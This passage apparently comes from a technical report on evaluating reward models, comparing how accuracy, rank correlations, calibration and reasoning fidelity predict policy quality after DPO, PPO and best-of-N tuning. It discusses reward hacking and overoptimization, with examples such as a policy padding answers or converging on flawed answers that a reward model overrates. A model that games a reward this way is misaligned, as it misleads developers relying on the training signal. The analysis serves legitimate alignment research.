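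| Separability | 0.40 | −0.36 to 0.84 | −0.20 |
| Row-wise Pearson | 0.33 | −0.43 to 0.82 | −0.42 |
| Confidence agreement | 0.12 | −0.59 to 0.73 | −0.60 |
| Kendall | 0.06 | −0.63 to 0.69 | −0.52 |
| Spearman | −0.05 | −0.69 to 0.63 | −0.62 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | −0.06 | −0.70 to 0.63 | 0.51 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so a useful Brier score would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation of −0.06 has the right sign but is practically zero.

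Frick and colleagues explain the order of the metrics by how fine-grained they are. Accuracy tests the reward model on individual pairs, which are also what DPO learns from. Row-wise Pearson correlation averages over all the battles between two language models, and Spearman correlation reduces the whole dataset to a ranking of 20 language models. A reward model's errors can cancel out in that ranking but still enter the training pairs, where they dilute or reverse what the policy learns from the correct ones.

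The explanation is plausible, but the data barely support the ranking it explains. Only accuracy has an interval that excludes zero, and that interval runs from almost no correlation to a nearly perfect one and overlaps all the others. Williams's test, which compares two correlations measured on the same items, gives p-values between 0.08 and 0.10 for accuracy against separability, confidence agreement or Spearman correlation. None of these differences is significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for testing several metrics.

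Accuracy also owes much of its lead over zero to the two Athene models, which have the two highest accuracies and tuned the two best policies. Without them, its correlation drops to 0.28, which can't be distinguished from zero with seven reward models. Accuracy still comes first among the metrics, though, because the others all turn against the results. (Four of PPE's authors also worked on the Athene models. The voting was blind, so this could not have swayed the voters.)

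Frick and colleagues computed seven metrics on seven sets of human-preference prompts and five more metrics on five correctness benchmarks, which makes more than 70 correlations from nine policies. The highest of these also need some discounting, because the best of so many will look good partly by luck. The paper's conclusion reports a correlation of 0.77 for PPE, while plain accuracy on the full human-preference test gets 0.71.

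### Reward models that the rankings misjudged

The results for individual reward models show why the ranking-based measures did badly. The fifth column of this table gives accuracy on the right–wrong pairs from PPE's correctness set.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Confidence agreement | Spearman | Accuracy on right–wrong pairs | Arena score after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 87.9% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 |
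| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 78.8% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 69.7% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy of the nine and the highest Spearman correlation. Someone choosing a reward model by how well it ranks language models would have picked it first, but tuning with it would have made the policy slightly worse. This is probably because tuning requires choosing between answers by the same language model, and its score on right–wrong pairs shows that it is the weakest of the nine at doing so.

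OffsetBias, by contrast, has the lowest confidence agreement and the lowest Spearman correlation of the nine, yet the policy tuned with it ranked fourth, 22 points above the starting policy. InternLM2-7B has the second-lowest confidence agreement, and its policy ranked third. These two reward models account for much of the weak correlation between confidence agreement and the human votes. Removing OffsetBias alone would raise that correlation from 0.12 to 0.34.

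Accuracy also fails to predict OffsetBias's success. On human votes, OffsetBias ranks eighth of nine in accuracy, slightly below the rule that prefers the longer answer. Nemotron is 0.2 points more accurate, but its policy finished 28 points lower than OffsetBias's. Only the results on right–wrong pairs suggest that OffsetBias would do well. It ranked second of the nine there, with an especially large lead on code.

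Voters' preference for long answers doesn't explain the gap between OffsetBias and Nemotron either. When the shorter answer won, Nemotron agreed with the voters more often than any other scorer did, so its policy could have lost votes from people who prefer long answers. But after the adjustment for length and formatting, its policy was still 27 points behind.

### Using a reward model's weakest category

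Frick and colleagues also tried summarizing a reward model by its worst results instead of its average. They used its scores on six kinds of prompt from the human-preference test: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, math, and prompts with similar answers. They rescaled each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a category with low scores overall would not always count as the weakest. Then they summarized each reward model by a quantile of its six rescaled scores, trying quantiles from the lowest score to the highest, and correlated the results with the human votes.

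Lower quantiles predicted the votes better for every metric except separability. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 near the bottom of the range.

For example, Nemotron's accuracy on instruction-following prompts is slightly above the average of the nine reward models, but on coding prompts it is 57.9%, against an average of 61.5%. Nemotron ranks slightly above OffsetBias by overall accuracy but slightly below it by accuracy in the weakest category, and the second ranking agrees with the human votes.

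Rescaling the accuracies across the nine tuned reward models gives the same pattern with a smaller peak. Accuracy on the weakest category has a correlation of 0.76 with the votes, and accuracy on the strongest has 0.61. The correlation is 0.79 for coding prompts alone and 0.57 for math prompts alone, so the weakest-category rule does no better than the best single category. All of these correlations lie well within the interval around 0.71. The rule is worth testing on other reward models, but nine are too few to establish it.

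The proposed reason also fits this experiment poorly. Frick and colleagues suggest that the policy can exploit any kind of prompt on which the reward model is weak. LMArena's blog post introducing PPE, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, links this to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better answers. But this policy trained on fixed pairs and never received a score for anything it wrote during training, so it could not search for weak spots. A simpler explanation is that bad pairs on one kind of prompt make the policy worse at that kind of prompt, and the voters submitted prompts of all kinds.

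### Correctness, style and RewardBench

The correctness set predicted the votes about as well as human preferences did. In a recalculation that averages over its five benchmarks, accuracy on right–wrong pairs correlates with the Arena scores at 0.66 and ROC AUC at 0.63. The best-of-N measures correlate somewhat more weakly, at 0.53 for the maximum score, 0.45 for the end score and −0.49 for the squared error, which is negative because lower error is better. This order matches the one Frick and colleagues report.

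They suggest that the best-of-N measures may matter less for DPO, because it trains on fixed answers, and more for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization. Yet the "chosen" answer in each training pair was the reward model's best-of-16 pick, so best-of-N measures should be relevant here. The differences between these correlations are small enough to be due to chance.

The benchmarks differed more. Accuracy on MATH had a correlation of 0.75 with the votes, the highest of the five, while accuracy on IFEval had a correlation of only 0.16. In the correctness set, AUC on answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the policy's direct predecessor, had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.67 for answers by Claude 3 Haiku, a model from a different company. These results don't support the idea that a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own kind of answers is the best guide, though nine reward models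 are too few to rule it out.

Adjusting the votes for style changes little. The Athene-RM-70B policy's lead over the starting policy shrinks from 38 points to 32, so voters' preference for length and formatting accounts for about a sixth of its gain. The correlation for accuracy on human votes falls from 0.71 to 0.66, while that for accuracy on right–wrong pairs falls only from 0.66 to 0.64. Frick and colleagues also noticed this small difference and suggest that correctness labels are less sensitive to style. That is likely, since a unit test's result doesn't depend on an answer's style, but a difference of a few hundredths is weak evidence for it.

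RewardBench did worst. Among the nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to get worse results in the human votes. The researchers had chosen the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the scores fell in a narrow range where small differences mean little. Such a selection can hide a real relation because it excludes the reward models that RewardBench would correctly have scored low.

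Developers may also have optimized their reward models for RewardBench until its top scores stopped being informative. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed more closely for reward models they had trained themselves than for those from outside developers, which is a sign of such optimization. The negative correlation is therefore a good reason not to choose between top reward models by their RewardBench scores, but it doesn't show that the benchmark fails to separate good reward models from bad ones.

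### Why the size of the scores could not matter

Each reward model affected its policy only by selecting two answers per prompt by rank. The two reward models in the first section's example, which push a policy in opposite directions under policy gradient, would have produced identical training pairs here.

The experiment therefore can't show whether reward variance matters. It can't test the calibration of score gaps either. The Brier score in the table above measures confidence about the order of 20 language models, so its near-zero correlation isn't evidence about whether well-calibrated gaps help.

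Results can differ in online training, where the reward model scores answers while the policy is learning. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge with eight billion parameters that was highly accurate on a fixed set of test answers. But during GRPO training, it gave all four answers in a group nearly the same score, close to the maximum. A judge of the same type with 1.7 billion parameters spread its scores more and produced the best policy in the comparison. The researchers looked at only eight groups per judge, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. In PPE's design, the larger judge would still have supplied a full set of pairs, and the pairs would not have shown how close its scores were.

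Because the rank-based design ignores the scale of the scores, it gives a cleaner test of whether a reward model puts answers in the right order. But accuracy measures exactly that, so the design favors accuracy over any metric that depends on the size of the scores.

### Newer reward models and online training

Frick and colleagues note that their results apply to one policy and one tuning method, and that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model. No published study appears to have repeated their test with newer reward models, or with online training and human votes. Several studies have tuned policies online but evaluated them by means other than human votes.

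The closest experiment to this one is by Malik and colleagues, who trained policies with PPO and measured each policy's average score on nine benchmarks instead of collecting votes. Their appendix also lists the accuracy of all 17 reward models on PPE's human-preference test. The correlation between that accuracy and the PPO results, calculated for this report, is 0.89, but it drops to −0.28 without two reward models that were deliberately trained on flipped labels. The other 15 have accuracies between 59.5% and 63.5%, a range less than half as wide as in the DPO experiment, and three of the most accurate are the Llama-based reward models that did badly with PPO. Accuracy on PPE can therefore identify a broken reward model, but in this setting it could not rank the other 15.

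*R-Align* (2026) reports a similarly weak relation for reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The average result after tuning had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy on PPE's human-preference test, 0.38 with accuracy on RewardBench 2, and 0.37 with accuracy on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset. The HelpSteer3 accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and such small differences again make a correlation hard to detect.

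Accuracy has predicted online results well when the test resembled the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to tune one policy with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60% of the variance in the results (a correlation of at least 0.77). Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10%. Shang and colleagues found a similar contrast using a second reward model as the ground truth. Accuracy on prompts from the policy gradient training set predicted the policy's improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with it.

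PPE's human-preference test was unusually similar to the experiment it predicted. Most of the training prompts came from the same pool as the test prompts, and users of the same website supplied both the benchmark's labels and the final votes. This may partly explain why accuracy on the test did well, and why it did better than RewardBench. A developer with different users can't count on the same correlation. The similarity doesn't explain why accuracy did better than confidence agreement or Spearman correlation, since PPE computed all three from the same battles.

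With online training, which reward model looks better can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies tuned with two versions of a four-billion-parameter judge that reasons before it answers, one specially trained for judging and the other used as released. The policy tuned with the specially trained judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy tuned with the released version stood at 542. The paper also compares checkpoints of one judge, which illustrates that the most accurate checkpoint on a fixed test need not produce the best policy. The DPO experiment measured each policy only once, after training on a fixed set of pairs, so it could not have detected a reward model that helps at first and does damage later.

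## Experiments with a simulated true reward

The cost of human votes limited the direct test to nine reward models. A cheaper design replaces the human raters with a second reward model, called the gold reward model, whose scores are treated as the truth. It can score any answer at almost no cost, so researchers can measure exactly how much true reward a policy gains or loses at each stage of tuning.

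### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their simulated true reward, or gold model, was a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized policies against these models with best-of-N and PPO.

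The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. This is overoptimization. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score under best-of-N followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance it is gone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. For PPO, $\log d$ replaces $d$ inside the bracket. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

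DPO-style methods show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth and found that the PPO formula fitted the results well.

Researchers still use this design, with larger models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion. The gain in gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving the policy further brings no more gain and risks overoptimization.

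### Accuracy and policy regret

Policy regret is the gap in gold reward between a policy tuned on the reward model being tested and one tuned directly on the gold model. Wen and colleagues express the result as a share of the possible gain:

$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy tuned on the reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy tuned on the gold model with the same settings. Suppose the average gold reward is 2.0 before tuning, 5.0 after tuning on the gold model and 4.1 after tuning on the reward model. The policy has kept 70% of the possible gain, and its regret is 0.9. (The paper treats this share as its measure of regret, although higher is better. Its positive correlations mean that more accurate reward models gave better policies.)

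Wen and colleagues trained ten copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each copy to get reward models of differing accuracy. They used each model in turn as the gold model and tested the other nine against it, for 90 combinations. Accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs that the two models ordered the same way. They optimized the policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using best-of-N with N = 1,280 and using PPO with no penalty for drifting from the initial policy.

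Accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with the share of gain kept under best-of-N, and 0.64 under PPO. Its correlation with human votes in the DPO experiment was similar, at 0.71. Accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variance in the best-of-N results and 41% in the PPO results, so reward models of similar accuracy could still produce policies with quite different regret. Best-of-N results are easier to predict, probably because the method only selects from answers that the starting policy already writes.

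The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they provide much less information than 90 independent tests would. PPO also adds noise. An appendix repeats the experiment with several penalties for drifting. With no penalty, the Spearman correlation is 0.48, but it is 0.61 in the main experiment for what appears to be the same setting. The appendix's highest correlation, 0.67 at a moderate penalty, is therefore weak evidence that a penalty makes accuracy more predictive.

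Random label flips are also a simple kind of fault. When Wen and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data, accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well than when they varied the size of the underlying language model. This may be because the reward models trained on different amounts of data were very similar.

### Which test pairs predict regret

Wen and colleagues found that taking the test answers from the policy itself did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor of regret. Under best-of-N, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 with the policy's own answers, compared with 0.75 for RewardBench's original mix of answers and 0.70 for answers by Vicuna-7B, an older model. Under PPO, the policy's own answers gave the highest correlation, 0.65 against 0.61 for the original mix, but the difference is about the size of the sampling error.

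The quality of the answers mattered more. The most predictive pairs contained a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-N, but a very good answer and a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes the policy further, to a point where most answers are good and the reward model has to pick out the best ones.

The category of the test prompts also mattered under best-of-N. Accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on math prompts, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy on any other category. Under PPO, math accuracy was the worst of the five predictors of math results, with a correlation of 0.15. This may be because training on one kind of prompt changes a policy's answers to other kinds. Replacing test prompts with paraphrases made little difference under best-of-N but steadily weakened the correlation under PPO.

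A benchmark can also collect more answers to each prompt. With five answers, accuracy over all ten pairs correlated at 0.66 with best-of-N results and 0.67 with PPO results, compared with 0.64 for both when using a single pair. Rank correlations between the reward model and the gold model were about as predictive as accuracy over all ten pairs.

Labelling five answers per prompt takes more work than labelling two, so Wen and colleagues also compared designs that needed the same amount of annotation. They simulated noisy raters with the Bradley–Terry model and counted the comparisons needed to sort the answers. Seven comparisons are enough to sort five answers, which labels all ten pairs. With the same amount of annotation, using more answers per prompt predicted best-of-N results better than using more prompts, though when the total amount was small, adding answers soon stopped helping. Using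 more answers per prompt had no clear benefit for predicting PPO results.

Expected calibration error was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. However, the test puts this metric at a disadvantage because it treats the gold model's ordering as certain even for near-ties. A perfect copy of the gold model would order every pair correctly but still have a high calibration error, because it would give many pairs a probability of only 60% or 70%.

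### From accuracy to overoptimization

Goodhart's law holds that a measure loses its value once people optimize for it. In its simplest form, regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the true quality plus independent noise, so choosing a high score partly means choosing lucky noise. Wen and colleagues use this form to work out what accuracy should imply about overoptimization. They assume

$$r = r^* + z, \qquad r^* \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_r^2), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

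where $r$ is the reward model's score, $r^*$ is the gold reward and $z$ is the noise. Among answers with score $c$, the average gold reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = c] = q\,c, \qquad q = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If $q$ is 0.5, half of every gain in score is real and half is noise. The paper calls $q$ the degree of overoptimization, although a value of 1 means no overoptimization.

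Accuracy depends on the same quantity. For two random answers, the difference in score and the difference in gold reward are both normally distributed, with a correlation of $\sqrt{q}$. The reward model gets the pair wrong when the two differences have opposite signs. Wen and colleagues solve this numerically, but a standard result for normal variables gives the answer directly:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{q}$$

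The same assumptions also determine regret under best-of-N. The noise widens the spread of the scores by a factor of $1/\sqrt{q}$, so the winning score is higher than it would be under the gold model by the same factor. Only a share $q$ of that score reflects gold reward, so best-of-N achieves $\sqrt{q}$ of the possible gain for any N.

| Accuracy | Real share of the gain in score ($q$) | Share of possible gain kept ($\sqrt{q}$) |
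|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

In this model, accuracy would be the only number a developer needs. More optimization would never do harm, because the gold reward rises in proportion to the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already pointed out that the falling curves they observed must therefore have an additional cause.

The data of Wen and colleagues depart from the model in the same way. Some reward models lie far from the predicted relation between accuracy and $q$. The gold score hardly fell as N grew when the gold model was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, but when it was one trained on 15% flipped labels, the gold score fell noticeably for almost every reward model tested, including ones of similar accuracy. The noise may have heavier tails than a normal distribution, or the scores may lose their connection with quality among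 unusual answers (extremal Goodhart), and neither problem can be detected from accuracy on ordinary pairs.

### Judging benchmarks by overoptimization

If overoptimization is what accuracy misses, a benchmark could be designed to track it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried this with 14 public reward models for math. They generated 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems and fitted Gao, Schulman and Hilton's best-of-N formula to two curves, one for the gold reward of the chosen answers, $f$, and one for the reward model's own scores, $g$. Their measure is the area between the curves relative to the area under the gold curve:

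$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the largest value of $x$. A lower $\gamma$ is better. $\gamma$ can be high even if the gold reward never falls. For example, under regressional Goodhart, with both curves in the same units, a reward model with 75% accuracy has a $\gamma$ of 1 and a gold curve that rises throughout.

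Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that needs fewer and still predicts $\gamma$. They compared 16 ways of building test sets from right and wrong solutions. The table gives the squared correlation with $\gamma$ for eight of them, using the correctness of the final answer as the true reward. The last two columns are for answers by two different policies.

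| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | To pass | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by a human | 1 by GPT-4 without RLHF | Right beats wrong | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 by GPT-4 without RLHF | Right beats wrong | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 by a random model | Right beats wrong | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 restylings of one answer | Right beats all | 0.21 | 0.07 |
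| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 by random models | Right beats all | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 by random models | Right beats all | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 by random models | 3 by random models | Every right beats every wrong | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 3 by random models | 3 by random models | Average over pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The first row uses RewardBench's method for building math pairs, and it predicts almost nothing. The human solutions in RewardBench average 219 tokens and the machine-written ones average 407, so a reward model can separate right from wrong by length, without checking any math. Test pairs should therefore differ as little as possible except in correctness. The biggest improvement comes from drawing the wrong answers from many language models. Restyling one wrong answer three times adds comparisons but little variety, and it helps far less than using three different wrong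 answers.

Kim and colleagues warn against treating $\gamma$ as the goal. Up to a point, designs that tracked $\gamma$ better also predicted PPO results better. But a design with a squared correlation of almost 0.9 with $\gamma$ reached only 0.74 with PPO results, while the best design for PPO exceeded 0.83. One likely reason is that $\gamma$ comes from best-of-N curves, which favors designs that test whether the top answer is right. Designs that averaged over all pairs tracked $\gamma$ less closely but tended to predict PPO results better.

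The warning makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak because the PPO runs covered only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other. With samples that small, a squared correlation of 0.74, or a correlation of 0.86, has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.97. The best design's figure is well within that interval.

Outside math, Kim and colleagues tested nine reward models with best-of-16. Their three-against-three design predicted results on code better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, its squared correlation with the results was not significant, though its Spearman correlation was above 0.6. RM-Bench's safety scores had a strong negative correlation with the results.

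### Low error with high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved a mathematical counterpart to the outliers in these experiments. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) shows that a reward model with low average error on test data can still lead to high regret. For a fixed test distribution, a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret. But for any given error above zero, there are realistic distributions under which a reward model with that error produces a bad policy, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

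An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one in 10,000 of the policy's answers contains a flaw that the reward model badly overrates, but the reward model is otherwise perfect. Only about one random pair in 5,000 includes a flawed answer, so pairwise accuracy is at least 99.98%. Best-of-32 picks a flawed answer 0.3% of the time, but best-of-10,000 picks one 63% of the time. Policy gradient training can make nearly all answers flawed. Going from one flawed answer in 10,000 to only flawed answers adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence, so with a penalty weight of 0.05, overrating flawed answers by about half a point is enough to make most answers flawed.

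Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as before, so it can multiply the reward model's average error by at most N, while policy gradient has no such limit. Training the reward model on more data from the starting policy may not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that if a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the starting policy's answers generally differs from the best fit to the tuned policy's answers, even with unlimited data.

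Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates how much regret a given accuracy allows when choosing among $K$ options. The worst case is

$$\text{regret} = (1 - \text{accuracy})\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

as a share of the full range of outcomes, up to a maximum of 1. The formula reflects the fact that a single wrong pair can be enough. If one of 32 answers is good and the reward model ranks one bad answer above it, 495 of the 496 pairs can still be in the right order, yet best-of-32 returns the bad answer. Accuracy therefore rules out the worst outcome only above 99.8%, which no reward model in the earlier sections comes near.

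Viola applies similar bounds to the correlations that benchmarks report. RewardBench 2 reports a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, but the correlation would have to exceed 0.987 to guarantee anything about the reward model a developer picks. Typical losses are much smaller than these worst-case bounds. In simulations with random errors, the worst-case loss that a correlation allowed was 31 to 180 times the average loss.

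### Distances between reward functions

Other researchers have looked for measures that do come with a guarantee. These measures compare a learned reward function directly with the true one, without training a policy. They come from work on robots and simulated environments, where an agent's actions move it from one state to the next and it collects a reward at each step.

Two reward functions can differ greatly in their numbers and still lead to the same behavior. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant changes nothing. Nor does potential shaping, which adds

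$$\delta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\delta$ is the rate at which later rewards lose value. Paying a robot for each step toward a target and charging it for each step away is an example. Over a whole run the extra payments cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

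Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built a distance called EPIC that ignores both kinds of change. It first subtracts averages from each reward function in a way that cancels any shaping, then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two results:

$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. It puts an upper bound on regret, provided the test data cover the situations that the optimized policies will encounter. The bound is weaker when situations that those policies often encounter are rare in the data.

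EPIC's averages include rewards for impossible moves, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. The training data contains no such moves, so a learned reward function may score them arbitrarily. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with DARD, which uses a model of the environment to keep the comparison close to moves that can happen.

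*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) then defined a family of distances that give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low regret. Two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. In small random environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance.

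These distances are hard to apply to language models. Computing them requires the true reward, but a preference dataset contains only choices between pairs of answers. Their guarantees also require data covering whatever the tuned policy might write, and any sample covers only a tiny fraction of possible answers. STARC's theory assumes a finite number of states and actions, and its worst case includes policies that no training run would produce. Estimates from samples can be poor even for a simulated two-joint robot arm, where Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions. If rewards apply token by token, removing the shaping also requires estimating how each partial answer will turn out.

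When a reward model scores only complete answers, shaping can only add a constant for each prompt, so EPIC essentially amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score and correlating what remains with the true reward. Wen and colleagues tested a very similar metric, the Pearson correlation between the reward model's scores and the gold scores within each prompt. This metric had a correlation of 0.66 with best-of-N results and 0.69 with PPO results, about the same as accuracy over the same five answers.

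### Shared blind spots

The main objection to the gold-reward design is that the gold model may have the same biases as the reward models it is used to evaluate. If both overrate long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers gains gold reward, and the experiment counts a failure as a success. Measured regret can therefore be too low, and a reward model can score well simply by resembling the gold model.

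The risk is greatest in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where all ten models share a base model and training data and differ only in the flipped labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also used the GPT-3 architecture for both the gold model and the models they tested. Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the reward models, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this mimics human preferences too complex for a reward model to capture. But a size gap does not remove biases that both models learned from similar data. Aouad and colleagues used different model families, but they trained their reward models on the gold model's labels, which could pass on its biases.

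Shang and colleagues also used a second reward model as the ground truth when they compared accuracy on training prompts with accuracy on RewardBench 2. The same objection therefore applies to their comparison.

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much this matters, because they computed $\gamma$ both with a gold reward model and with the actual correctness of the answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the squared correlations of the 16 benchmark designs differed by at most 0.006 between the two methods. For MetaMATH-Mistral-7B they differed by up to 0.11, but the ranking of the designs changed only by two swaps between neighbors. A developer using either method would have reached the same conclusions about how to build a benchmark.

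That result applies to math, where Kim and colleagues chose the gold model because it was the best of the group at finding correct answers. Open-ended writing and advice have no answer key for choosing or checking a gold model, and biases toward length, confidence or flattery are most likely to affect every model at once on those tasks.

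## Checking whether a reward model prefers an answer for the right reasons

A bare score doesn't show why a reward model prefers an answer. A generative reward model, or judge, offers more to inspect. It is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, writes a comparison, and then names the better answer. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of what the comparison contains.

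A judge with only two possible verdicts can easily be right for a bad reason. *R-Align* gives the example of a user whose presentation went badly. One reply is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is clinical and has none. The first is better because it is sympathetic. A judge that prefers it for the bullet points still gets this pair right, but a policy tuned with that judge could learn to put bullet points in clinical replies.

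Two research groups published measures of this problem in February 2026. Both compare a judge's reasons with a set of reference reasons.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

*R-Align* starts from two judges, the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a larger model specially trained for judging. Their accuracy is nearly identical on three benchmarks. (The researchers split each RewardBench 2 item into three pairs, which makes it easier than the original test.)

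| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Faulty reasons, Qwen3-14B | Faulty reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers then used each judge to tune Qwen3-8B with PPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena. Another language model had written a reference answer to each prompt. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer to the reference and −1 otherwise. Answers more than 60% longer than a short reference, or more than 40% longer than a long one, also earned −1.

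The reward rose steadily with both judges. With Qwen3-14B, the policy's average score on eight benchmarks also kept improving, from 53.9 before tuning to 59.1. With RRM-32B, the benchmark average collapsed during training, a clear case of overoptimization that could not be predicted from the accuracy scores.

The last two columns of the table show what the researchers call spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts that rest on faulty reasons. They combine it with accuracy into a fidelity score, the share of all pairs in which both the verdict and the reasons are right:

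$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

On HelpSteer3, this gives 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B.

A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, checks whether the reasons are faulty. It first writes a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3, it merges the human reviewers' written comments into one explanation. The other two benchmarks have only labels, so Gemini is given the label and explains why the winning answer is better. It then picks out the decisive factors in the reference explanation and checks whether the judge's reasons include them. Vague remarks, such as that one answer is more detailed, don't count.

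### How well fidelity predicts tuning

The researchers tuned policies with seven judges and correlated the average results with each judge's benchmark scores. The second column of figures below was recalculated from the published scores without RRM-32B.

| Measure | All seven judges | Without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Fidelity, RewardBench 2 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Fidelity, PPE | 0.96 | 0.92 |
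| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy, PPE | 0.22 | 0.65 |

Fidelity has the highest correlations with tuning results of any measure covered so far, but most of its advantage over accuracy comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without that judge, accuracy also predicts the results fairly well, and six judges are too few to show which measure predicts them better. On HelpSteer3, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.99 for fidelity and from about 0 to 0.98 for accuracy.

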